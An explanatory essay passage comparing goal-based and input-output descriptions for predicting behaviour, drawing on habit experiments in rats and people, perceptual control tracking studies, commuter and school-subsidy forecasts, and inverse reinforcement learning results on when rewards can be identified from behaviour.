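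False beliefs cause a different kind of error. In the table above, a controller that has the false belief that b is still 1 behaves exactly like the fixed amplifier, although it has the goal and would adjust if it had correct information about the motor. Dennett's rule is to assume that a system believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. This works well in familiar surroundings, but the rule is least reliable immediately after a change, when the argument most depends on it, because the system has had little time to learn the relevant truths.

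The forecaster can often fix this by finding out what the system has seen. A driver who has passed a sign about the closed bridge will probably take another road, and one who hasn't may drive up to the barrier. Lucas similarly argues that outsiders can predict people's responses to government policy only when "agents and observers share a common view" of what is coming. Economists have some hope of forecasting the effects of a clear rule that a government announces and keeps to. But if it makes a series of unexplained decisions, people will work out the pattern slowly and unevenly, and Lucas thinks nobody can forecast how. He adds that for policies designed to fool people, the old relations are no more trustworthy than the new theory.

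### The assumption of rationality

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects to Dennett's "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". On Dennett's account, we attribute to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have and predict that it will act rationally. Stich thinks much of the approach is close to true, but wants a "derationalized" version.

A shopper is choosing between two identical coats with the same list price. One shop takes 50 per cent off. The other takes 25 per cent off, and then another 25 per cent off the reduced price. A rational shopper who wants to save money will choose the first shop, because the other shop's two discounts together come to less than 44 per cent. But a shopper who adds the percentages will see no difference and may choose the nearer shop. We can predict this from her goal of saving money if we take into account her mistaken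 belief about the discounts, rather than what she ought to believe.

Dennett accepts that nobody is perfectly rational. His method starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downwards as circumstances require. This is reasonable, but each revision relies on a fact about how the particular system thinks, and the method was appealing because it let us do without such facts. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both imitate a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes are modelled on Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a different strategy. The same beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three, but Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's, so anyone who wants to predict mistakes has to know how the system works internally.

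I don't think Stich's objection defeats the argument. It changes what the forecaster has to know, but the shopper's goal still matters, since she would reject a third shop that offered only 10 per cent off. The objection does make the argument weaker for difficult choices than for easy ones, because most people can see that 50 per cent off is better than 10.

### When the mapping predicts better

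The mapping will predict better than the goal if the system cannot adjust, or has not yet had the time or information to do so. It will predict at least as well when the change leaves the best mapping the same. Suppose somebody pushes the balanced pole to twice the largest lean on record. The condition is new, but the best gain stays the same because it depends on a, b and q/r, and not on x. Both descriptions predict an action of three times the lean, and the mapping takes less calculation.

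A system near the limits of its abilities also stops behaving as its goal suggests. Simon observes that a bridge in ordinary use is just a level surface for vehicles, and that we learn about its materials only when somebody overloads it. Similarly, a controller designed to reverse a motor quickly will do so until the task requires a faster reversal than the motor can produce. Beyond that point, the motor's own properties determine what happens. An engineer can predict the result from measurements of those properties, but not from the goal alone.

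Predicting from a wrong goal can be less accurate than assuming that the old mapping still holds. In the control example, an observer might have thought the controller's goal was to make any lean shrink at a fixed rate. Both that goal and the true one fit a gain of 3 with the old motor, but the wrong goal implies a gain of 1.50 with the new motor, where the correct gain is 2.30. The old mapping's prediction of 3 would have been closer. If the new motor had been only 10 per cent stronger, the correct gain would have been 2.87, and the wrong goal and the old mapping would have missed it by nearly the same amount. When a change is small, even the right goal improves the prediction only slightly.

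A forecaster who can keep taking new measurements may not need the goal for long. A few observations with the new motor are enough to show that the gain is now 2.30. Economic forecasters do something similar when they lower their next predictions by the average amount by which recent ones were too high. Lucas reports that such methods forecast well over short periods, and that his criticism is only occasionally important for this work. One exception is an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. People who expect their full income to return soon will cut their spending by much less than the old relation implies, and the difference will appear immediately, before the forecaster has any new data to learn from.

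## Experiments where the two descriptions predict different behaviour

An experimenter can compare the two descriptions by letting a system settle into a regular pattern and then changing something so that the pattern no longer serves the goal. Psychologists have done this with rats, babies, and adults at computer screens. Economists have done something similar with commuters and families.

### Rats and spoiled food

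Adams and Dickinson devised the best-known test, outcome devaluation, in 1981. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. We can describe it by a mapping, in which being near the lever leads to pressing, or by a goal, which is to get pellets. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains how the test separates the two descriptions. Away from the lever, the experimenter reduces the rat's desire for the pellets, either by letting it eat its fill or by using a drug to make it nauseous after it eats them. The mapping predicts that, back at the lever, the rat will press as often as one that still wants the pellets, while the goal predicts that it will press less.

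The lever delivers no pellets during this final test. If it did, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now produces unpleasant food, and it might press more slowly whichever description was right.

In 1982, Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food lost its value, but those that had made 500 pressed as much as rats that had no reason to dislike it. Both groups had pressed for food until then, so an observer might have attributed the same goal to both. The 500-press group behaved like the fixed amplifier described earlier, whose past record matched that of a controller with a goal.

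Long training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that their rats' responses stayed sensitive to the value of the food after extensive training.

*Stimulus control of habits* reports a more recent experiment that tested rats first without food and then with it. Twenty rats learned to press whichever of two levers matched a signal. Some then became ill after eating sugar pellets, while the others had a harmless injection. When the levers delivered nothing, both groups pressed the correct lever about equally often, as the input-output description predicts. When the levers delivered pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less. The goal description was therefore correct only after the rats had received pellets from the levers again. They may have learned a new input-output mapping by then, and this experiment can't rule that out.

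### The same test with people

Many psychologists expected long practice to turn people's actions into habits too, and Tricomi and colleagues reported such a result in 2009. In their experiment, 16 people pressed keys for two snacks for one day, and 15 others did so for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The three-day group reduced its pressing for that snack less than the one-day group did.

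De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through practice and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal, others 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students with more practice were no more likely than those with less to keep protecting the wrist that was now safe.

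Two of the five experiments copied Tricomi's closely, with 64 people in one and 51 in the other. The table shows how much people's rate of pressing, in presses per second, changed between the end of training and the test.

| Experiment | Training | Average presses in training | Change for the snack they still wanted | Change for the snack they were full of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 |
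| First copy | 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 |
| Second copy | 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 |
| Second copy | 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 |

If practice had made the pressing habitual, the difference between the last two columns would be smaller after three days. In the first replication it grew from 0.66 to 0.84, and in the second it barely changed, from 1.41 to 1.39. The people in the second replication also did a faster test, in which each picture stayed on the screen for only 0.8 seconds. They pressed about 22 times in 27 trials for the snack they wanted, and fewer than three times for the other.

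People may still have habits despite this result, since three days in a laboratory is very little compared with years of driving to the same office. De Wit and colleagues also point out that they told participants every day that they need not press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi did so only on the first day. The daily reminder may have kept their participants thinking about the food. But the timing of the instruction may also explain Tricomi's original result, because her one-day group heard it on the day of the test and her three-day group heard it two days before.

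The tests may be at fault. The other standard test reverses the effect of the action, so that pressing now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test fails to detect habit induction in humans (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite error, in which experimenters mistake goal-directed actions for habits because they haven't really removed the value of the reward. For example, someone who has eaten a bowl of popcorn but would like more has a good reason to keep pressing. An experimenter who thinks this person no longer wants popcorn attributes the wrong goal to them, and will wrongly conclude that a goal can't predict the pressing.

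### Keeping a cursor in place

People can adjust to some changes within a fraction of a second. In the experiments that Powers ran alongside his analysis of feedback, a practised person used a stick to move a cursor, a short bar of light, up and down a screen. A computer added a slowly varying random disturbance, so the cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and the disturbance. The person could see the cursor but had no other sign of the disturbance.

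Asked to hold the cursor level with the centre of the screen for a minute, people typically kept it there with an average error of about 2 per cent of full scale. To do this they had to move the stick in almost a mirror image of the disturbance, and the correlation between the two was normally above 0.99 in size. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they show no straight-line relationship.)

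Another experiment tested whether a person would maintain a practised hand movement or the cursor movement it produced. The person first moved the cursor up and down in a slow rhythm with no disturbance, so the hand and the cursor had the same rhythm. The computer then began to disturb the cursor. The cursor kept its rhythm and the hand's movements became irregular, as expected if the person's goal was to move the cursor rhythmically. A description based on the hand's movements would have predicted that the hand would keep its rhythm and the cursor would wander. Powers judged the rhythm by eye, but the hand's irregular movements were large and obvious.

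He also changed the connection between the stick and the cursor, so that each centimetre of stick movement had a third as much effect near the centre as at the edges. If a disturbance pushed the cursor a quarter of the way to the edge, the person now had to move the stick halfway to cancel it, instead of a quarter of the way. People adjusted with no loss of accuracy, and most noticed nothing different. A table of disturbances and stick positions from the earlier runs would have been wrong by a factor of two for this disturbance, while someone who knew the goal and the new connection could have predicted the stick's position.

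Powers describes typical runs and doesn't say how many people took part. His results are good evidence of what a practised person can do, but they don't show how much people differ.

### The test for the controlled variable

In those experiments the forecaster could learn the goal from the instructions. To find a goal that nobody has stated, Powers proposes what he calls the test for the controlled quantity. In outline, the experimenter does the following:

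1. Guess a variable that the system may be keeping steady.
2. Disturb that variable, and calculate how much it would vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance.
3. Measure how much it actually varies. If this is about as much as expected, try another guess.
4. If it varies much less, block the system's view of the variable. If the system was really controlling it, the variable should stop being steady.

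Powers tried the test with four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. One stick moved the first and third cursors in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. The person picked a cursor and held it steady. Suppose the stick and each disturbance have a variance of 100, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the stick's movements were unrelated to the disturbances, every cursor would have a variance of 200. If three cursors have variances near 200 and the second has a variance of 4, the person is controlling the second. When Powers covered the controlled cursor with cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

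The test depends on guessing the right variable. In a further experiment, people controlled some other feature of the display, such as the distance between two cursors. Suppose someone keeps the first and fourth cursors level, again with disturbances of variance 100. They do this by holding the stick at half the difference between the two disturbances, which gives the stick a variance of 50. Each of the two cursors then has a variance of 50, compared with an expected variance of 150. That looks like weak control of each cursor. But the distance between them hardly varies, although its expected variance is 400. An experimenter who tested only single cursors would miss the goal and might attribute the odd result to clumsiness.

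Powers counts at least 16 such features a person could control with this one stick, though only one at a time. The display and the stick are the same in every case, so the difference must be the person's choice of feature.

### Predicting the next run

Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, made forecasts before the behaviour took place. One person used a stick to keep a cursor beside a target that moved up and down at a steady speed. They fitted three models to this first run:

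- A stimulus-response model maps the target's position to the hand's. The hand's position is 0.89 times the target's, minus 0.8.
- A plan model repeats the movement learned in the first run, whatever the target now does.
- A control model moves the hand at a speed proportional to the error, which is the difference between the actual gap from cursor to target and the gap that the person prefers.

They then changed the task twice without adjusting the models. In the second run, the target's speed varied at random. In the third, a hidden disturbance moved the cursor as well. The table gives the correlation between each model's hand positions and the person's.

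| Run | Stimulus-response | Plan | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, used for fitting | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| New target speeds | 0.989 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| New speeds and a hidden disturbance | 0.296 | 0.119 | 0.996 |

The stimulus-response model's hand position is just a rescaled target position, so the model and the target must have the same correlation with the person's hand. For the second run, Bourbon and Powers report 0.989 for the model and 0.966 for the target, so one of these figures must be wrong. Either way, the simple mapping predicted that run well, because the target was still the only thing that mattered and following it still required the same hand positions.

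In the third run, the control model's predictions had a correlation of 0.969 with the cursor's real positions, against 0.385 for the stimulus-response model. The control model contains much more than the person's goal of keeping the cursor on the target. A prediction based on that goal alone, that the cursor would be exactly on the target, has a correlation of 0.940. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing the goal, and a little more came from knowing how quickly the person corrected errors.

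The control model is also an input-output description of the person, although its makers present it as an alternative. Its input is the gap between cursor and target, its output is the hand's position, and its state is where the hand was a moment ago. The fitted rule moves the hand at about 86 screen units a second when the error is 10 units. Bourbon and Powers reply that anyone who treats the gap as the stimulus has abandoned the stimulus-response theory, because the person's own actions affect the gap. Their objection is fair against a theory in which independent stimuli cause behaviour, but a terminal description doesn't require an independent input, as the thermostat's switching rule shows. The third run refutes the mapping from target to hand but not the mapping from gap to hand.

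An experiment can separate that mapping from the goal only if it makes the mapping harmful. Marken and Powers did this in 1989, in an experiment that Powers describes in a note printed with Bourbon and Powers. Without any visible sign, they reversed the connection between the handle and the cursor, so that the usual correction made the error larger. For about the first 0.4 seconds, the person and the control model both drove the cursor away from the target faster and faster. The person then acted to regain control, but the model did not. So the mapping correctly predicted the person's first response, and the goal predicted what the person did next. Marken and Powers then added a second level to the model that reverses the correction when it detects a runaway error. The new model can handle the reversed connection, but only because they had seen how people respond to it.

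Bourbon and Powers tested only one person and built the rival models that did worse themselves. A larger study by Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, supports part of their result. They fitted a control model to each of 20 adults and used it to simulate that person's tracking at least a week later. Each person's own model did better than models fitted to other people. The target path was new each time but there was no hidden disturbance, so the result shows that people's goals and ways of correcting errors are stable, but doesn't show that the model can predict behaviour in a new kind of task. People asked to keep two marks level may consistently keep one slightly above the other, and fitting this preferred gap as part of the model made the simulations more accurate.

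### What babies expect

People seem to start predicting by goals very early. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The babies watched it repeatedly until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed either the same jump or a straight path to the larger circle. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so if they had learned only the circle's movements, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new. They looked longer at the jump, which makes sense if they thought the circle was trying to reach the other one and no longer needed to jump.

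A second group of babies first saw the same jump with the barrier placed where it blocked nothing, and they didn't look longer at the jump in the test. This suggests that the first group's result wasn't simply due to babies finding jumping more interesting. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* concludes that infants can judge whether an action is a rational way to reach a goal. The same team reported evidence from nine-month-olds in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998).

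The main rival account is that infants recognise goal-directed things by how they move, a proposal that Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, attributes to several theorists. This could explain why infants attribute a goal to a circle. It doesn't by itself explain why the position of the barrier changes which ending surprises them, since both groups had watched the circle make the same jump.

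The experiment is evidence about how babies predict the circles' movement. It doesn't test whether attributing goals to the circles is a good way to predict that movement. The experimenters made both endings, so a baby who expected the straight path was right only when they played that ending.

### Commuters and a new railway

In the early 1970s, planners wanted to know how many people would use Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway nearing completion around San Francisco. Their usual tool was the gravity model, which divides a city into zones and assumes that travel between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the time or cost of the journey. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, explains that such a model helps little with a railway that doesn't yet exist.

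He started instead from what individual travellers want. He assumed that people choose whichever way of travelling suits them best, given its cost, its time and their own tastes, and he estimated how much these things matter from the choices they were already making. In its simplest form, his model gives each option a score V and predicts that the share of people who choose it will be

share = e^V / (the sum of e^V over all the options)

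If driving scores 2 and the bus scores 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will drive and 27 per cent will take the bus. If planners add a train whose time and cost give it a score of 0, the predicted shares become 67 per cent for driving, 24 per cent for the bus and 9 per cent for the train. A forecaster can therefore predict the train's share before anyone has taken it.

McFadden and his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, made their forecast before BART opened, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975.

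| Way of getting to work | Forecast share | Actual share | Forecast minus actual, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15 per cent. McFadden's was almost exactly right, but he says this was partly for the wrong reasons. His model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so it gave too little weight to how easily they could reach a station by car or bus. It also put too many people on buses and too few alone in their cars. The formula may have contributed to this, because it makes a new option take the same proportion of people from every old one. In the example above, the train takes 9 per cent of the drivers and 9 per cent of the bus passengers. If a real train attracts mostly bus passengers,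 the formula will leave too many people on buses and too few in cars, as McFadden's forecast did.

The official figure was also not a fair test of forecasting without goals. McFadden describes it as very loosely based on a gravity model, with "a dollop of BART boosterism". His forecast shows that a description of what people want can predict, at least roughly, how they will respond to an option they have never had, but not how well a careful statistical forecast would have done.

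### Mexican families and a school subsidy

A later forecast could be checked more reliably. Mexico's government introduced PROGRESA, a programme that paid families to keep their children in school, as a randomised experiment, so researchers could compare families who were offered the money with similar families who weren't. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2002) based their forecast only on families who had not received a subsidy, which meant the control group and the other group before the payments began.

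A forecaster can use families without a subsidy to predict how people would respond to one, because many of the children could work for wages. Suppose a child could earn 100 pesos a week and the rest of the family earns 500. The family has 500 if the child goes to school and 600 if the child works. A subsidy of 30 pesos for attending school raises the first figure to 530. Suppose another family has no subsidy, a child who could earn 70, and other members who earn 530. It also has 530 if the child goes to school and 600 if the child works. If both families care only about money and schooling, and have the same tastes, they should make the same choice. The forecaster can therefore predict what the first family will do with a subsidy from what the second does without one.

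Todd and Wolpin built a much more detailed model than this, in which parents make decisions over many years about schooling and having children. Their 2006 paper, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, reports that the model's predicted effects track those in the experiment. They then used the model to compare subsidies the government had never tried.

The two descriptions can also work together in this example. A purely statistical table of school attendance by wages and income would include the second family, and so the right forecast, but it has no column for subsidies. Choosing which row applies to a family with a subsidy requires an assumption about what families want. That assumption could be wrong. If parents took the payment as a sign that the government thought school was important, for instance, a peso of subsidy might have more effect than a peso of wages,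 and the forecast would be too low.

Neither this forecast nor the BART forecast was compared with a strong statistical forecast made from the same data. The two studies are evidence that a goal-based description can predict the effects of an untried policy, and weaker evidence that it predicts them better than any other method would.

### Which changes favoured which description

The goal description predicted behaviour best when a change meant that different actions were needed to get the same result, and the system could quickly detect that its old actions weren't working. The hidden disturbance and the altered stick are the clearest cases, because the error was constantly on the screen. People who had eaten enough of a snack didn't need to see an error, because they knew what pressing the key would bring.

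The input-output mapping predicted behaviour as well as the goal description, or nearly as well, when the old response still suited the new conditions, such as when only the target's speed changed. It predicted behaviour better than the goal description when the system had no time to adjust, as in the first 0.4 seconds after the reversal, and when long training had made a rat's pressing insensitive to the value of the food.

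In most of these experiments, the researchers had an unusually good idea of the goal because they had made the rats hungry or told people where to keep the cursor. With the commuters, they had to estimate how much people minded walking, and the forecast was wrong.

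## When behaviour fits many goals, or any goal

An experimenter who tells people to hold a cursor steady knows their goal from the start. Someone with only a record of behaviour has to infer the goal, and this can go wrong in two ways. The first is triviality. People can find some goal to fit any behaviour, so a fit may carry no information. The second is underdetermination, in which several goals fit the record equally well, even though each rules out many other behaviours.

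### Goals that fit anything

Mesarovic's definition of a goal includes a satisfaction relation R, which contains the acceptable pairs of performance and tolerance. If R contains every possible pair, every action achieves the goal in every circumstance, and a room at 40 degrees is as satisfactory as one at −10. Every system seeks this goal, so we can't use it to predict what any system will do.

The version in which a system minimises its performance function G is just as easy to satisfy. We can give the system only one action and let the process turn each input into the observed output. That action has the lowest value of G, whatever G is, because there are no others. Any function from inputs to outputs can therefore be described as a goal-seeking system, as Mesarovic claimed. But the process is just the input-output mapping under a new name, and it determines the outputs whatever G is.

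Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else. For the thermostat, that means 1 for having the heater on at 18 degrees, 1 for having it off at 22, and so on. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward will behave exactly as the thermostat does. This goal rules out a lot of behaviour, unlike a goal that accepts everything. But writing it down requires the switching rule, so it predicts only what the rule already predicts.

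In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat proposed that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above a pool, and a coin lies 4 metres below the surface and 7 metres to the side. Light moves through water at about three quarters of its speed in air. A straight path would enter the water 3 metres along and take as long as 11.79 metres of travel in air. A path entering 5 metres along would also take 11.79. Light enters 4 metres along, where the trip takes the least time, equivalent to 11.67 metres of travel in air.

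This goal rules out the straight line, and if somebody fills the pool with another liquid, we can work out the new path from the speed of light in that liquid. But an ordinary rule about how light bends at a surface, based on the ratio of its speeds in air and in the liquid, predicts the same path as the goal does, whatever the liquid. Light also lacks the persistence of a missile or a commuter. If somebody holds a card across the fastest path, the light doesn't take the next fastest one, and the coin is left in shadow. And in some curved mirrors, light takes a path that is slower than nearby paths. Physicists therefore now require only that small changes in the path make almost no difference to the time, a condition that is hard to describe as a goal.

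Mesarovic is said to have remarked that the goals people give to physical systems are artificial. This fits his view, in Klir's volume, that there may be more than one way to describe a system as goal-seeking. "Artificial" seems a fair word for the goal of least time, although it mostly gives correct predictions.

### Restricting the form of the goal

A claim about a system's goal is more informative if we decide in advance what form the goal may take, because some behaviour will then fit no goal of that form. In 1964, Kalman asked which control laws are optimal for at least one cost function, rather than which law is optimal for a given cost function.

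In the balanced-pole example, with a and b both equal to 1, the controller's goal is to minimise the total of q·x² + r·u², where q, the penalty on leaning, is zero or more and r, the penalty on effort, is positive. The gain formula then gives 1 + √(1 + q/r), which is always at least 2. Any gain above 1 keeps the pole up, so a gain of 1.5 works. But the formula gives 1.5 only if q/r is −0.75, and a negative q would reward leaning instead of penalising it.

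The table shows why no mixture of the two penalties favours a gain of 1.5. It gives the totals over time, starting from a lean of 1.

| Gain | Total of x² (leaning) | Total of u² (effort) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 1.5 produces more leaning and takes more effort than a gain of 2, because the weaker correction lets the lean last so long that the controller has to keep pushing. Compared with a gain of 2, a gain of 3 reduces the leaning but takes more effort, so it is a sensible choice if the goal puts enough weight on reducing lean.

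Suppose we cut the feedback loop at one point and send in a signal. The "return difference" compares that signal with what comes back round the loop. Kalman proved a general result: a stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. For very slow signals, its size in our controller is 0.5 when the gain is 1.5, and 2 when the gain is 3.

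A measured gain of 1.5 therefore rules out the hypothesis that this controller is making a trade-off between leaning and effort, but no measurement could rule out the looser hypothesis that it has some goal. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* shows how quickly a hypothesis about goals stops ruling anything out once a wider form of goal is allowed.

The 2020 paper proves that, for linear systems that change in discrete steps, every stabilising feedback rule is optimal for some positive quadratic cost of a more general kind.

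Something similar happens with the pole if we allow the cost to include a term that combines x and u. The cost (u + x)² + x²/4 makes 1.5 the best gain. The first term penalises the controller for departing from u = −x, so this cost comes close to rewarding the controller for doing what it already does.

The restriction has to come from something other than the behaviour, such as knowledge of what the designer wanted. Rejecting the hypothesis also assumes that the controller uses the correct value for the pole. A controller that incorrectly uses 0.5 for a, and has q/r = 0.75, will also have a gain of 1.5.

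### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under it. To avoid such degenerate answers, Ng and Russell used rules of thumb. One, described in Martin's lecture slides, is to prefer a reward under which the observed action beats the second best by a wide margin. Another, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is to prefer a reward that is zero in all but a few states.

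These rules exclude the zero reward, but they can also pick the wrong candidate. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may order tea every day, and an observer using the margin rule would infer a strong preference.

The remaining ambiguity may not matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer for that purpose. For example, doubling both of the pole controller's penalties doesn't change the predicted behaviour with either the old motor or a new one.

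Potential shaping is a less obvious harmless change to the reward. Suppose the delivery robot from earlier values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its size. We add a bonus of 3.6 for reaching the stairs and a penalty of 4 for leaving them. If the robot leaves on the next step, the penalty counts as 3.6 and cancels the bonus. Each step spent waiting at the stairs adds a penalty of 0.4, so the robot can't gain by staying there. The robot will behave as before, though someone reading the new reward might think that reaching the stairs was one of its goals. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and others with proving in 1999 that such changes never alter which policies are best in any environment.

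Other changes to the reward leave the robot's behaviour the same only while its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a faulty door means that turning left takes the robot to the office half the time and to a cupboard half the time. Turning left is worth 1 on average if the reward is 2 for the office and 0 for the cupboard, 0 for the office and 2 for the cupboard, or 1,000 for the office and −998 for the cupboard. If somebody repairs the door so that left always leads to the office, turning left becomes worth 2, 0 or 1,000 respectively.

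| Change to the reward | Behaviour in the old surroundings | Behaviour in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Double everything | Same | Same |
| Add a bonus at the stairs and take it back afterwards | Same | Same |
| Move reward between the possible results of one action, keeping the average | Same | May differ |
| Change the reward for something that could not happen before | Same | May differ |

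The table assumes an agent that always takes the best action. Such an agent reveals little about how much better that action is. If the robot always turns left, we learn only that left is better than right. If it turns left 86 times in 100, and chooses by the formula that McFadden used for commuters, we can calculate that left is better by 1.8. An agent that makes mistakes can therefore reveal more about its goal than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues find that, similarly, when people compare two examples of behaviour, noisy judgements can identify a reward more precisely than perfect ones. But this holds only if the observer knows exactly how the mistakes arise and has unlimited data.

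### Watching the same goal in a second setting

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that make mistakes of this kind. They want to identify the specific reward an agent faces because, as they argue by citing Lucas's criticism of economic models, a reward that only reproduces current behaviour is no basis for predicting behaviour after conditions change.

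They prove that observing an agent in a single setting cannot identify its specific reward. For any assignment of long-term values to the states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward consists of 40 numbers. Because the probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to 1, the policy fixes only 30 of those numbers and leaves the other 10 free. The observer therefore can't separate what the agent gets immediately from what it expects to get later.

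The robot shows how a second setting helps. Suppose the door now works, turning left leads to the office, and turning right leads to the cupboard. The robot turns left 86 per cent of the time, so left has a total advantage of 1.8. Some of that may come from turning left as such, and some from reaching the office one step later, which counts for 0.9 as much. Three of the many possible divisions are:

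| Reward for turning left | Reward for reaching the office | Turns left when the office is on the left | Turns left when the office is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 86% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 0 | 86% | 86% |

Watching the robot for longer in the first building won't distinguish these candidate goals, but watching it in a building with the two rooms swapped will, because each goal predicts a different share there. This is harmful ambiguity, in which the goals predict the same behaviour so far but different behaviour when conditions change.

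Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different settings is generally enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The second setting can also have the same layout as the first but a different rate of discounting. If the robot valued the next step at 0.5 instead of 0.9, it would turn left 73, 80 and 86 per cent of the time under the three candidates, respectively.

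A second building with the same layout but different wallpaper would not help to tell the candidates apart, and one that differs only slightly would help very little. Suppose left leads to the office nine times in ten and to the cupboard once, while right does the reverse. The first candidate then predicts 81 per cent and the third 86 per cent, and a hundred trials would not reliably distinguish them. Cao and colleagues warn that their result can be unstable when an observer has to estimate the policy from limited data.

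The proof also assumes that the agent has the same reward in both settings and acts on it as the observer supposes. This assumption becomes partly testable when the agent has more actions to choose from. In the case with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknown values, so there may be no single reward that explains both policies. The observer would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the goal had changed or the agent had reasoned differently.

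### When a recovered reward transfers

A forecaster or designer who has inferred a reward in one setting may want to use it in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can fail badly, and the faulty door is an example of their theorem. If the reward may depend on where each action leads, then for every action whose consequences have changed, the data from the old setting are compatible with any average reward in the new one. Even a small change in an action's consequences is enough to cause this.

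The theorem no longer applies if we restrict the form of the reward, much as a restriction made claims about the pole informative. If the robot's reward depends only on which room it is in, turning left can't be rewarding in itself. That leaves only the first row of the last table, and one building is enough to identify it. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which an observer can recover rewards that don't depend on the action.

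Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour still work when the environment changes. In adversarial methods like theirs, one program learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and its output serves as the learner's reward. The rewards their version recovered were robust to changes in how the environment responds to actions, so they could use these rewards to train new policies even when the environment differed significantly from the one used in training. Their method greatly outperformed earlier ones.

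*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), which also tries to learn rewards that work under different dynamics, points out that the 2017 method assumes the true reward depends only on the state. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that only has to reach a room, but wrong for the pole controller, whose penalty r·u² depends on the action.

The experiments by Fu and colleagues are evidence that a designer can reuse a recovered reward to train a new agent. They are weaker evidence that the reward predicts what the original expert would do, because they don't test the expert in the changed environment.

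### When the agent's reasoning is also unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

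Without further assumptions, any reward fits any policy. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. They may also have no preference, and a planner (the procedure that turns a goal into moves) that produces these moves whatever the goal. Every pair of goal and planner that fits the behaviour has a reversed pair that fits equally well, with the opposite goal and a planner that does with each goal what the original would do with its opposite. For example, perfect play fits a player who wants to win and is as good as possible at winning, but it also fits one who wants to lose and is as bad as possible at losing.

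Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the system's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. By this measure, the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, since it takes little more than two minus signs to produce. The pair with no preference and the pair that rewards the agent for whatever it does are among the simplest of all. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language to make any chosen answer short.

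Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people find sensible are more complex than these. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. If someone offers more for chocolates after thinking of a high number, a sensible description has to specify how much of the offer reflects a wish for chocolate and how much is error. It also has to account for the effect seeming stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of their case with examples and state it as a conjecture.

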